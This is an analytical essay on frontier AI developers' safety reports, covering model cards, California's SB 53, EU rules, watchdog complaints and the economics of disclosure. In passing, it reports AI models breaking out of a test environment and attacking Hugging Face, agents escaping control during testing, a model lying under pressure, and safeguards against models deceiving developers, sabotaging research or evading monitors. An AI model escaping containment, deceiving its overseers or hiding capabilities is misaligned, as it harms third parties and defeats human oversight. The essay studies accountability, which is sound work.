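Both excuses fit Bicchieri's observation that people sometimes escape a norm by avoiding the situations it applies to, or by disputing what kind of situation they are in. The Ik, a hunter-gatherer people, repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help that they would later have to repay. They had reason to do this only because they knew the norm of repaying help. Likewise, a company that calls a model "experimental" or "not frontier" accepts that a frontier model in general release should have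 a report.

xAI didn't offer an excuse for Grok 4. It launched the model in a livestream, and the software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4*, couldn't find the company's benchmark scores in writing. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, the company did not answer questions about whether a system card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

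The most prominent objections came from rivals. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major labs. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also complained that there was no system card. Futurism quotes Barak as saying that he had been reluctant to comment as a competitor, but that "it's not about competition". Both had an interest in the matter, since a company that does the work of producing safety reports gains if its competitors have to do it too. Their objections may still be sincere, because in Bicchieri's account people who follow a demanding norm have good reason to care whether others do.

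Marks wanted to know which tests xAI had run and whether the results called for extra safeguards. xAI answered in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), six weeks after the launch. On text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, Grok 4 scored 60% through the developer interface and 71% in the consumer app, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI had responded with filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. It also reported that Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases on a test that pressures models to lie.

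The delay also probably made the card less informative. xAI tested the versions that customers were using in August, after adding instructions that greatly reduced harmful answers, so the card's near-perfect refusal scores may not describe the model that people used in July.

### What xAI did next

xAI became much more punctual after Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is dated September 19, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) November 17, in each case the day of the model's release. Both models went through the same in-house test of harmful requests as Grok 4. So did the next version, as xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) explains. Once a company has built its tests and written one report, the next is much cheaper, so xAI may have needed less outside pressure to continue than to start.

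The company, by then operating as SpaceXAI, was late again with Grok 4.5, whose card is dated six days after the launch. This was the company's first model since going public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken California law by not publishing a transparency report with the model. The Grok 4.6 card is dated August 12, the day of that model's launch. But Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reports that this model also came out without a card, so SpaceXAI may have posted it a little later.

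These newer cards also serve a different purpose. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes its primary purpose as setting out the model's capabilities, to show where it is most useful. It begins with about ten pages of coding, office and research benchmarks, most of them with rivals' scores alongside. It does cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and resistance to manipulation. But where the Grok 4 card compared the virology score with that of human experts, the new one gives Grok 4.5's 65.5% with no human score, and calls the model's biological and chemical knowledge "solid but sub-threshold". A reader who had only the newer card would not learn that 65.5% is about three times what experts scored. (The comparison is rough, because the Grok 4.5 test included images.)

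A company may publish a report because it helps sell its product, so publication alone is weak evidence of a social norm. The safety sections are better evidence of outside expectations, since a company gains less from showing how often its model helped with harmful requests.

The first version of a card may also contain mistakes. SpaceXAI revised its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after the model's launch, correcting results on four tests, including ones on hacking, self-harm and honesty. OpenAI also had to replace some of GPT-6 Astra's health scores after launch. The possibility of such corrections is a reason for readers to check for a later version, but it doesn't justify a developer withholding the first.

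### Did any sanction hurt?

Bicchieri describes informal sanctions that range from gossip through open censure to ostracism. AI developers have often been censured but not ostracized. On July 14, 2025, five days after Grok 4 launched, the US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling, so the department evidently didn't treat Grok 4's missing card as disqualifying.

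| Sanction | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism by rivals' researchers | Marks and Barak on Grok 4 | A card after six weeks, then punctual ones until July 2026 |
| Press coverage | Fortune on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | A promise from Google and a card two weeks later; no reply from xAI |
| Lawmakers' letter | British parliamentarians on Gemini 2.5 Pro | A denial from Google |
| Public rankings | The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | No clear change |

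Press coverage was followed most closely by a result. Google promised a report in response to Fortune's questions and published one about two weeks later. It might have done so anyway, but the questions at least forced it to commit publicly. xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, didn't answer similar press questions.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The letter came too late to affect the model's first card, which had been public for four months. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

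Rankings are weak for a different reason, because they can shame a company only if it looks worse than its competitors, and the Future of Life Institute grades all of them harshly. The Center for AI Safety reports that no developer scored above a C+ in the July 2026 edition. The best grade a year earlier was also a C+. Scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index do vary widely, but xAI got its 14 out of 100 after it had started publishing cards on time. That index covers so many other topics that a company can fix its safety reports with little effect on its score.

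All three companies later improved their conduct. OpenAI published system cards with GPT-5 in August 2025 and with GPT-6 Astra a year later. Google published a card for Gemini 3 Pro in the month of its release, together with a separate report on severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) notes that it includes more information than earlier cards.

The critics may not deserve the credit for this, because the law was changing at the same time. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, eighteen days before the date on the Grok 4 card, and according to the card, the tested versions were available in the EU. California's law followed in January 2026. An improvement between April and July 2025 would have been much better evidence that criticism works by itself. But xAI had seen Google and OpenAI criticised that spring and still launched Grok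 4 without a report, which suggests otherwise.

The criticism may have influenced the law more than it directly influenced the companies. Bankston argued in April 2025 that if developers kept breaking their own promises, lawmakers would have to write requirements that companies couldn't shirk. California passed its law that September.

### How long does a report have to be?

In July 2026, David Rein, who led the creation of the GPQA benchmark, called extensive safety reports an important norm. The researcher Andy Jones responded with page counts: 319 for Anthropic's Fable, 77 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 26 for Google's Gemini 3. He added that Gemini 3.5 had no model card.

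The page counts can't all refer to the same kind of document. Anthropic puts nearly everything into one file, while Google splits its reporting between a model card, a web page on test methods and a separate report on severe risks. The 26 pages are probably the severe-risk report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, in which case the count excludes the model card. Including the card would narrow the gap, but not by much if it is about as long as Google's other cards.

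Companies also include different subjects. In Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, the alignment assessment took up 65 of 147 pages. Another developer might publish that kind of research separately or not do it at all, and readers can't tell which from a page count.

Layout also matters. The Grok 4.6 card reaches page 40, which puts it ahead of Gemini 3 on Jones's measure. But 21 of those pages cover capabilities, often with one bar chart per page, and about 12 cover safety.

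A checklist gives a better comparison than page counts. When Reed and colleagues scored the spring 2025 reports on biological and chemical tests, Anthropic's best-documented test met about twice the share of requirements that Google's did. In Jones's page counts, the ratio is twelve to one. The checklist scores cover older models and only one area of risk, so the two ratios don't measure the same thing, but they suggest that many of the extra pages cover additional topics rather than describe each test more fully.

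Jones was wrong about Gemini 3.5, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) came out in May. He may have meant the larger Pro version, which Google had not released. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* describes it as stuck in training. Google DeepMind (2026) still listed Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash as its most capable models in an August 26 card for its audio models.

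However, the Flash card supports his broader complaint. It is seven pages long and refers readers to the older Gemini 3 Flash card for the training data, known limitations and safety policies. For severe risks, Google relies mainly on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reasons that 3.5 Flash is unlikely to reach any of the company's Critical Capability Levels, because 3.1 Pro reached none and 3.5 Flash is not materially more capable in the relevant ways.

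That is a reasonable way to avoid repeating expensive tests, but the argument depends on its second step, and the card offers little evidence for it. Google writes that 3.5 Flash excels at coding and at working as an agent, both of which matter for cyberattacks. Google ran extra cyber tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached an alert threshold, and it concluded that 3.5 Flash was below the critical level, but the card gives no scores from those tests. Google uses the same argument in the card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, a cheaper model, where it is easier to accept.

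Critics have found gaps in Google's longer documents too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the Gemini 3 report doesn't name the outside organisations that tested the model. Named testers could at least say whether Google had described their findings correctly.

Rein and Jones don't necessarily contradict each other, because Rein was describing what developers ought to do and Jones what they do. On Bicchieri's definition, a norm of extensive reporting requires developers to expect long reports from one another, and nobody who had seen Jones's figures would expect that from Google. The same figures do support a norm of publishing something, because every company on his list had done so.

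### Which developers does it cover?

In Bicchieri's account, a rule can be a norm in one group but not in another. Most objections to missing reports concern a few American companies.

A company that releases a model's weights for anyone to download can still draw criticism for its safety report. The White House commitments don't address open-weight releases, an omission that GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted at the time. But when Meta released Llama 4, an open-weight model, in April 2025, critics complained that its safety report was too short and lacked detail. OpenAI published a model card with its open-weight models, gpt-oss, that August. A report is arguably more important for such models, because the developer can't withdraw them if it finds a problem later.

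Chinese developers face much weaker expectations, at least from Western critics. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a technical paper that described the training at length but contained no assessment of dangerous capabilities. Western commentators wrote much more about R1's cost and performance than about the missing safety report. DeepSeek added a safety assessment when the journal Nature published the paper in September, after reviewers had asked for more information. Unlike xAI's critics, the reviewers could recommend that the journal reject the paper.

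The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 newsletter has a small example of the double standard. It reports the complaint about Grok 4.5's missing transparency report, then covers the launch of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in a single sentence about its capabilities. One short news item proves little, but it fits the broader record. Zhipu and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments and still had not published a safety framework by late 2025, yet they drew far less public criticism than Google did for a three-week delay. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, had not signed, so critics could not accuse them of breaking a promise.

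Publishing a report on a flagship model meets most of Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm among the leading American developers. They know the rule, usually follow it, and tend to explain themselves when they don't. Nobody has shown that they would stop if their rivals did, and legal duties have made that harder to test since 2025. The expectation doesn't extend to any particular length or content. Critics want the report on launch day, and by late 2026 the largest developers usually deliver it then, but the delays of 2025 brought them little more than a few weeks of bad press.

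## What changes when reporting becomes a legal duty?

California can now fine a large developer that releases a new frontier model without a safety report. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The European Union already imposed similar duties, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow on January 1, 2027.

### Three sets of rules

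| | California, SB 53 | EU, AI Act and code of practice | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Signed in December 2025, not yet in force |
| Training compute that brings a model under the rules | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵, as a presumption | More than 10²⁶ |
| What the public gets | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risks | Information on safety protocols |
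| What only the government gets | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Full framework and model report; incident reports | Incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

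A developer that signs the EU's voluntary code of practice can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is mandatory. One that doesn't sign has to show this in some other way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Under that chapter, a developer sends a full report on each new model to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, by the time it releases the model. A developer that sends an interim report has up to 15 more working days to send the full one.

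The report has to explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI says that in its own practice this includes the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues found that every report they scored in 2025 lacked something similar, a concrete account of what would have changed the developer's conclusions. European regulators can now read such an account, but the public may see only a summary.

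New York amended its law to follow California's closely, so much of what follows should apply there too. Congress could still override both laws. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a comprehensive AI bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, was still before Congress in mid-November.

### How SB 53 works

SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. It doesn't set any risk thresholds or name any tests. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which lists ten subjects that a framework has to address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside testing and the risks from using a model inside the company. The developer decides what to promise on each subject, but breaking a promise violates the law.

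A developer can change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must include summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to follow the framework. A system card that contains all this is enough. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses, and the penalty clause doesn't apply to them.

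These definitions rule out two excuses that companies made in 2025. Google had called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, but SB 53 exempts a release only if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. OpenAI had said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning, so a model can still be covered when a better one exists. But developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders often can't be certain that a particular model is covered.

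The law also lets a developer redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and must keep the full version for five years. Readers can then tell a redaction from a test that the company never ran.

Other information never reaches the public. Large developers send summaries of risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and so are reports of critical safety incidents. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised figures on incidents. Employees who assess these risks can report suspected violations to the Attorney General, and the law protects them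 from retaliation. They may be the only people who can tell when a company breaks a promise about its internal work.

Late amendments made the bill milder. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and moved the internal-use assessments out of public view. They also added an exception to the ban on false or misleading statements for those a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

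### The February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the company's first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later complained about Grok 4.5, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required at that level. Those safeguards protect against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

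The Midas Project had read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards for any model with a High cyber rating. OpenAI replied that this was a misreading. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the model's system card, which says the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts that the model lacked this autonomy.

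The Midas Project answered both points. It argued that OpenAI couldn't establish that the model lacked autonomy, because an older and weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, thought the original wording was clear and that OpenAI was calling it ambiguous to avoid admitting a breach.

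Only a court could settle which reading is right. The statute's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failure to follow a framework. If The Midas Project's reading is correct, an honest misunderstanding might reduce the penalty without removing the violation. But a developer is free to write OpenAI's narrower condition into its framework, so a court could object at most that OpenAI hadn't done so in time.

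The argument resumed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, asking where the safeguards were now that a model had clearly shown long-range autonomy. The attack suggests that at least one newer model met the extra condition, in which case even OpenAI's reading would require the safeguards. It is not evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had been autonomous five months earlier.

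### The September complaint about missing risk tiers

The legal position changed in May, when OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. On September 14, eleven days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times during the year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) lists three releases since May whose system cards gave no risk tier in any of the new framework's four categories: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September.

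OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It again described the Preparedness Framework, which it had used to rate all these models, as the foundation of its approach.

The omission is much more serious for loss of control than for cyberattack or harmful manipulation, because no Preparedness rating can substitute for the missing verdict. For cyberattack, readers can infer Tier 3 from Astra's Critical rating, and for harmful manipulation, OpenAI has no tiers to assign.

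It is less clear whether OpenAI had promised to publish that verdict. In the framework, OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that most of its loss-of-control tiers are still exploratory. It says it will document its assessment results in a transparency report and publish details in system cards or elsewhere, but it doesn't explicitly say that these will include a tier.

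However, OpenAI also writes that it reviews the tiers in each category when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it did this for Astra, it had a result on loss of control, which SB 53 requires it to summarize; otherwise, it skipped a step in its own process. OpenAI could reply that the Astra card's long section on alignment, which includes tests of evading monitors, is that summary. A court would then have to decide whether summarizing the evidence is enough when the framework describes a verdict.

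OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed its reporting in response. It revised the Astra card at least twice in September, but for other reasons. It clarified its alignment tests on September 9, before Fortune reported the complaint, and later corrected the health scores. Its November ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra were again High and Critical, the Preparedness Framework's terms. OpenAI also mostly kept to its earlier approach in the next system card after the February complaint. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) presents that model's cyber safeguards as building on those for GPT-5.3-Codex.

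### What the state has done

California has not announced a finding on either complaint. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI, but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

Around the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and of misleading the public about its precautions. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit seemed to single the company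 out over a problem that every major lab has found. The court has not ruled on the accusations.

The caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and doesn't mention SB 53. The state can use the unfair competition law to pursue breaches of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53. But the state's introductory summary of its case is about the attack and similar incidents, and contains nothing about missing risk tiers or GPT-5.3-Codex.

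Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the attack fell outside SB 53, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, regards this as a mistake. The reason is probably the law's definition of a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any harm, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and the developer wasn't running a test meant to provoke such behaviour. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California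 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed the year before.

The lawsuit also shows that a company that breaks a voluntary promise may have to defend itself under older rules against misleading customers, even if SB 53 doesn't cover the document containing the promise. The state argues in part that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies after assuring the public that its safeguards were adequate.

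### Are omissions easier to spot, and do they cost more?

Departures are easier to spot when reporting is a legal duty. The 2023 White House commitments had no deadline, and a company could argue about which models they covered. SB 53 requires the report by the time of release and lists what it must contain. The Midas Project could compare three system cards with a published framework and name the item it thought was missing. It could make a similar case against SpaceXAI over the late Grok 4.5 card, although critics had noticed a year earlier, without relying on a statute, that Grok 4's card was missing.

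The evidence that omissions have become expensive is much weaker. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a smaller share for every larger one. If a court found against OpenAI on all three releases and treated each as one violation, the company would owe at most $3 million. The EU can impose much larger fines. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million.

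An investigation can be a bigger burden than the fine. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, and withheld details of the full set of incidents. If both allegations are true, legal pressure obtained a number that matters to anyone judging OpenAI's safety reports, but a company could still resist giving the details. This investigation concerned an attack on another company, though, and nobody has yet shown that a missing paragraph in a system card would lead to the same scrutiny.

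### Does the duty reward vague promises?

A law that punishes developers for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write rules they are unlikely to break. Johnston describes SB 53 as a very low bar because a company can choose almost any plan and change it when necessary.

The fine itself gives developers only a small incentive to be vague. Suppose a developer makes six covered releases a year, each with a 10% chance of breaking a precise promise, and the state has a 30% chance of winning the maximum penalty after a breach. The expected fine is 6 × 0.1 × 0.3 × $1 million = $180,000 a year. If vaguer wording cuts the state's chance of winning to 5%, the expected fine falls to $30,000, which saves the developer $150,000, or 0.03% of $500 million in revenue. If these invented numbers are roughly right, lawsuits, demands for documents and headlines probably matter more than the fine.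 Vague wording offers some protection from those too.

OpenAI's two frameworks are the best available evidence for this effect. The Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against misalignment at a High cyber rating, subject to the dispute about autonomy. At the Critical level, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Three months after the first complaint, OpenAI designated a second framework for SB 53. Its section on safeguards commits the company to "appropriate safety mitigations" but doesn't assign any to a particular tier. The law already requires some of the most easily checked commitments, such as publishing material changes within 30 days and reviewing the framework every year.

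Having two documents also makes it harder to tell which promises are binding. In February Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under California law, and in July she described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. Both descriptions may have been right when she gave them, because OpenAI designated the other document between those dates. But OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, which would give a court some reason to look at both.

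The softer wording has other possible explanations. A document that has to satisfy regulators in both California and Europe may need to be more general. OpenAI also kept its stricter policy alongside the new framework. The new framework covers more risks, and even a vague commitment on a new risk is more than OpenAI had written down before.

Frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't have caused the vagueness in those earlier documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The low scores partly reflect demanding criteria and a young field.

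It is also unclear whether the law caused any company to weaken a promise. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments" and to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Anthropic had changed its pause commitments in February, a month after SB 53 took effect, as we would expect if legal risk were the motive. But Anthropic said it was responding to competition from less careful developers, and the policy it changed is not the one it wrote for California.

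There is even less evidence that developers now report only what the law requires. The Astra card contains far more than the summaries SB 53 requires. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash is short, but no shorter than its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out before California passed the law. Better evidence should accumulate as large developers revise their frameworks, because they must now publish a justification for each material change.

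## What should a reader infer from a missing or unusual result?

SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments, but it doesn't tell them which benchmarks to put in a headline table. A developer can therefore leave out a test its rivals report without breaking any rule, and readers have to work out what the omission means. The classic answer from economics, that they should assume the worst, follows only under conditions that AI reporting often doesn't meet. Even when those conditions hold, people in experiments tend to be too trusting.

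### The case for assuming the worst

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, they know that the seller has counted them, and the seller can't lie about the number. If the seller gives no number, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said so. For the same reason, they should take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six. Grossman showed that buyers can draw these conclusions even if the seller has no competitors.

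Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, came to the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal his data but can't misreport it. If buyers can tell when he is withholding data, they assume it is unfavourable, so he does best to reveal everything.

Suppose that a developer's result on some test has a quality level from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and that the developer wants readers to think as highly of it as possible. If nobody disclosed anything, readers would assume the average, which is 3. The argument then runs in steps:

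| Levels still silent | What silence suggests | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. At first, a developer with a 3 has no reason to disclose, because readers already assume that a silent developer scored 3. Once the developers with 4s and 5s have disclosed, readers will assume that a silent developer scored 2, so the developer with a 3 has to disclose too. In the end only the developers with the worst result stay silent, and readers know that a silent developer got that result.

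The same reasoning applies to vague statements. Google wrote that Gemini 3.5 Flash was below its critical level for cyberattacks, but gave no scores. A reader who followed Grossman would assume that the model was only just below that level. The assumption would be unfair if Google had another reason to withhold the scores.

### Can readers check what they read?

Grossman assumes that buyers can check any statement without effort or expense, as they can when they count apples. Readers of AI evaluations come closest to this when the benchmark is public and anyone can use the model. They can't check a developer's score on a private test at all.

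It is even harder to check that a developer has reported everything. Milgrom acknowledges that his result requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the data. He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few results. The salesman can then show his best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

Suppose a developer runs ten tests, each scored from 0 to 100, and reports only three scores, 90, 80 and 70, which average 80. If the other seven scores are spread evenly between 0 and 70, they average 35, and the average of all ten is 48.5. A reader can make this correction only if they know the developer ran ten tests.

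*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) studies what happens when readers don't know how much evidence exists. A new hedge fund often trades privately for a while before it takes outside investors, and then shows them part of its record. The investors don't know when the private trading began, so any record, however long, could leave out earlier losses, and they remain suspicious. A reader who sees a model's average over five runs has a similar problem, because the developer may have made fifty. A preregistration would resolve this doubt, but Reuel and colleagues' database contains none.

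### What if disclosure is expensive?

The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the argument in 1983. In Smith's simplified version, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a firm discloses only if its result is better than what others would infer from its silence by at least that cost.

In the example with five levels, suppose disclosure lowers a developer's payoff by the equivalent of 0.75 of a level. Developers with a 4 or a 5 still disclose. So does a developer with a 3, because disclosing leaves it with 2.25 and silence would leave it with only 2. A developer with a 2 stays silent, because disclosing would leave it with 1.25, less than the 1.5 it gets from silence. Unravelling therefore stops early, and a reader can infer only that a silent developer has a 1 or a 2.

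With a continuous range of results, the stopping point is the result T at which disclosing and staying silent are equally good. If c is the cost, T satisfies:

T − c = the average of all results below T

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, developers disclose only scores above a threshold T, and disclosure carries a burden equivalent to losing c points. The average undisclosed score is then T/2. A developer scoring exactly T does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c. If the burden is 10 points, developers with scores below 20 stay silent, and a reader's best estimate of their scores is 10. If it is 50 points or more, nobody discloses, and readers learn nothing from silence.

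*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that complete unravelling can survive a positive disclosure cost, especially if very bad results are fairly common or the cost varies. In the five-level example, a cost of 0.25 would change nothing, because a developer with a 2 would still prefer the remaining 1.75 to 1.5. The outcome can also depend on what readers already assume. At a cost of 0.75, a developer with a 2 does better to disclose if readers take silence to mean a 1, so suspicious readers can get more information out of developers than trusting readers can.

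Adding an existing score to a table takes almost no effort, so effort is a poor excuse for leaving out a standard benchmark that the developer has run. Developers have better reasons for not publishing human comparison scores, which someone has to collect, or details that would help an attacker.

Disclosure can also help rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that finds evidence of a dangerous ability in its own model. Publishing a warning lets others protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the developer is ahead and speed up its own research. In the model, the most advanced developers have the most to lose from this, so they publish warnings less often.

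Suppose that half the developers with such evidence are advanced, and that any of them would gain 4 by publishing. A rival speeds up after half of all warnings, and when that happens an advanced developer loses 6 and a less advanced one loses 2. The average loss is therefore 3 for advanced developers and 1 for the others, which leaves gains of 1 and 3 before subtracting the effort of preparing the report. If that effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 on the same scale, advanced developers publish one time in twelve and the others three times in twelve. Only a quarter of the warnings then come from advanced developers, although they make up half of those with something to warn about.

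In Ding's theoretical model, a developer that publishes no danger warning may have a stronger AI system than one that publishes a warning. Ding doesn't measure whether real developers behave this way, but the theory shows that a missing warning can mean the opposite of a missing performance result, which can suggest a weaker system.

### Did the developer run the test at all?

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't hurt the business. One answer, as Smith explains it, is that investors don't know whether the manager has any information. A manager who has none can't prove it, so one with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for a manager who has none.

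Suppose that, out of 100 developers, 50 never ran the test and the other 50 divide equally among the five levels. Readers have no reason to think worse of the 50 who didn't run it, so they estimate those at 3. If the ten developers with a 1 and the ten with a 2 also stay silent, the average for all 70 silent developers is (50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) ÷ 70, or about 2.57. A developer with a 2 is better off hiding in this group, while one with a 3 is better off disclosing. The result depends on how many developers readers think have run the test:

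| Share that never ran the test | Who hides a result | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Level 1 | 1 |
| 10% | Level 1 | 1.71 |
| 50% | Levels 1 and 2 | 2.57 |
| 90% | Levels 1 and 2 | 2.94 |

A missing score is only weak evidence of a bad result if almost nobody runs the test. Researchers have published many more safety benchmarks than developers report, so readers can infer very little from the absence of any particular one. An omission is more informative when a developer reported the benchmark for three models in a row and then left it out for the fourth, because the developer almost certainly still has the software and probably ran the test.

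A developer that says it has results but doesn't publish them should look worse than one that says nothing. When an adviser to xAI said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, he ruled out the most innocent explanation for the missing results, which was that the tests hadn't been run. The model card xAI eventually published included a virology score far above that of human experts, the kind of result a suspicious reader would have guessed. This is only one case, and xAI may have delayed publication for other reasons.

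### Do people read silence correctly?

Even if all the other conditions hold, unravelling happens only if readers distrust silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested whether people do so in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. The figures here come from their 2018 revision, which covers 324 people, mostly undergraduates.

In each of 45 rounds, the computer paired people at random and made one the sender and the other the receiver. It showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing, and the receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the number, and senders earned more the higher the guess, whatever the number was. Everyone knew these rules, and receivers knew that a blank message meant the sender had chosen not to report.

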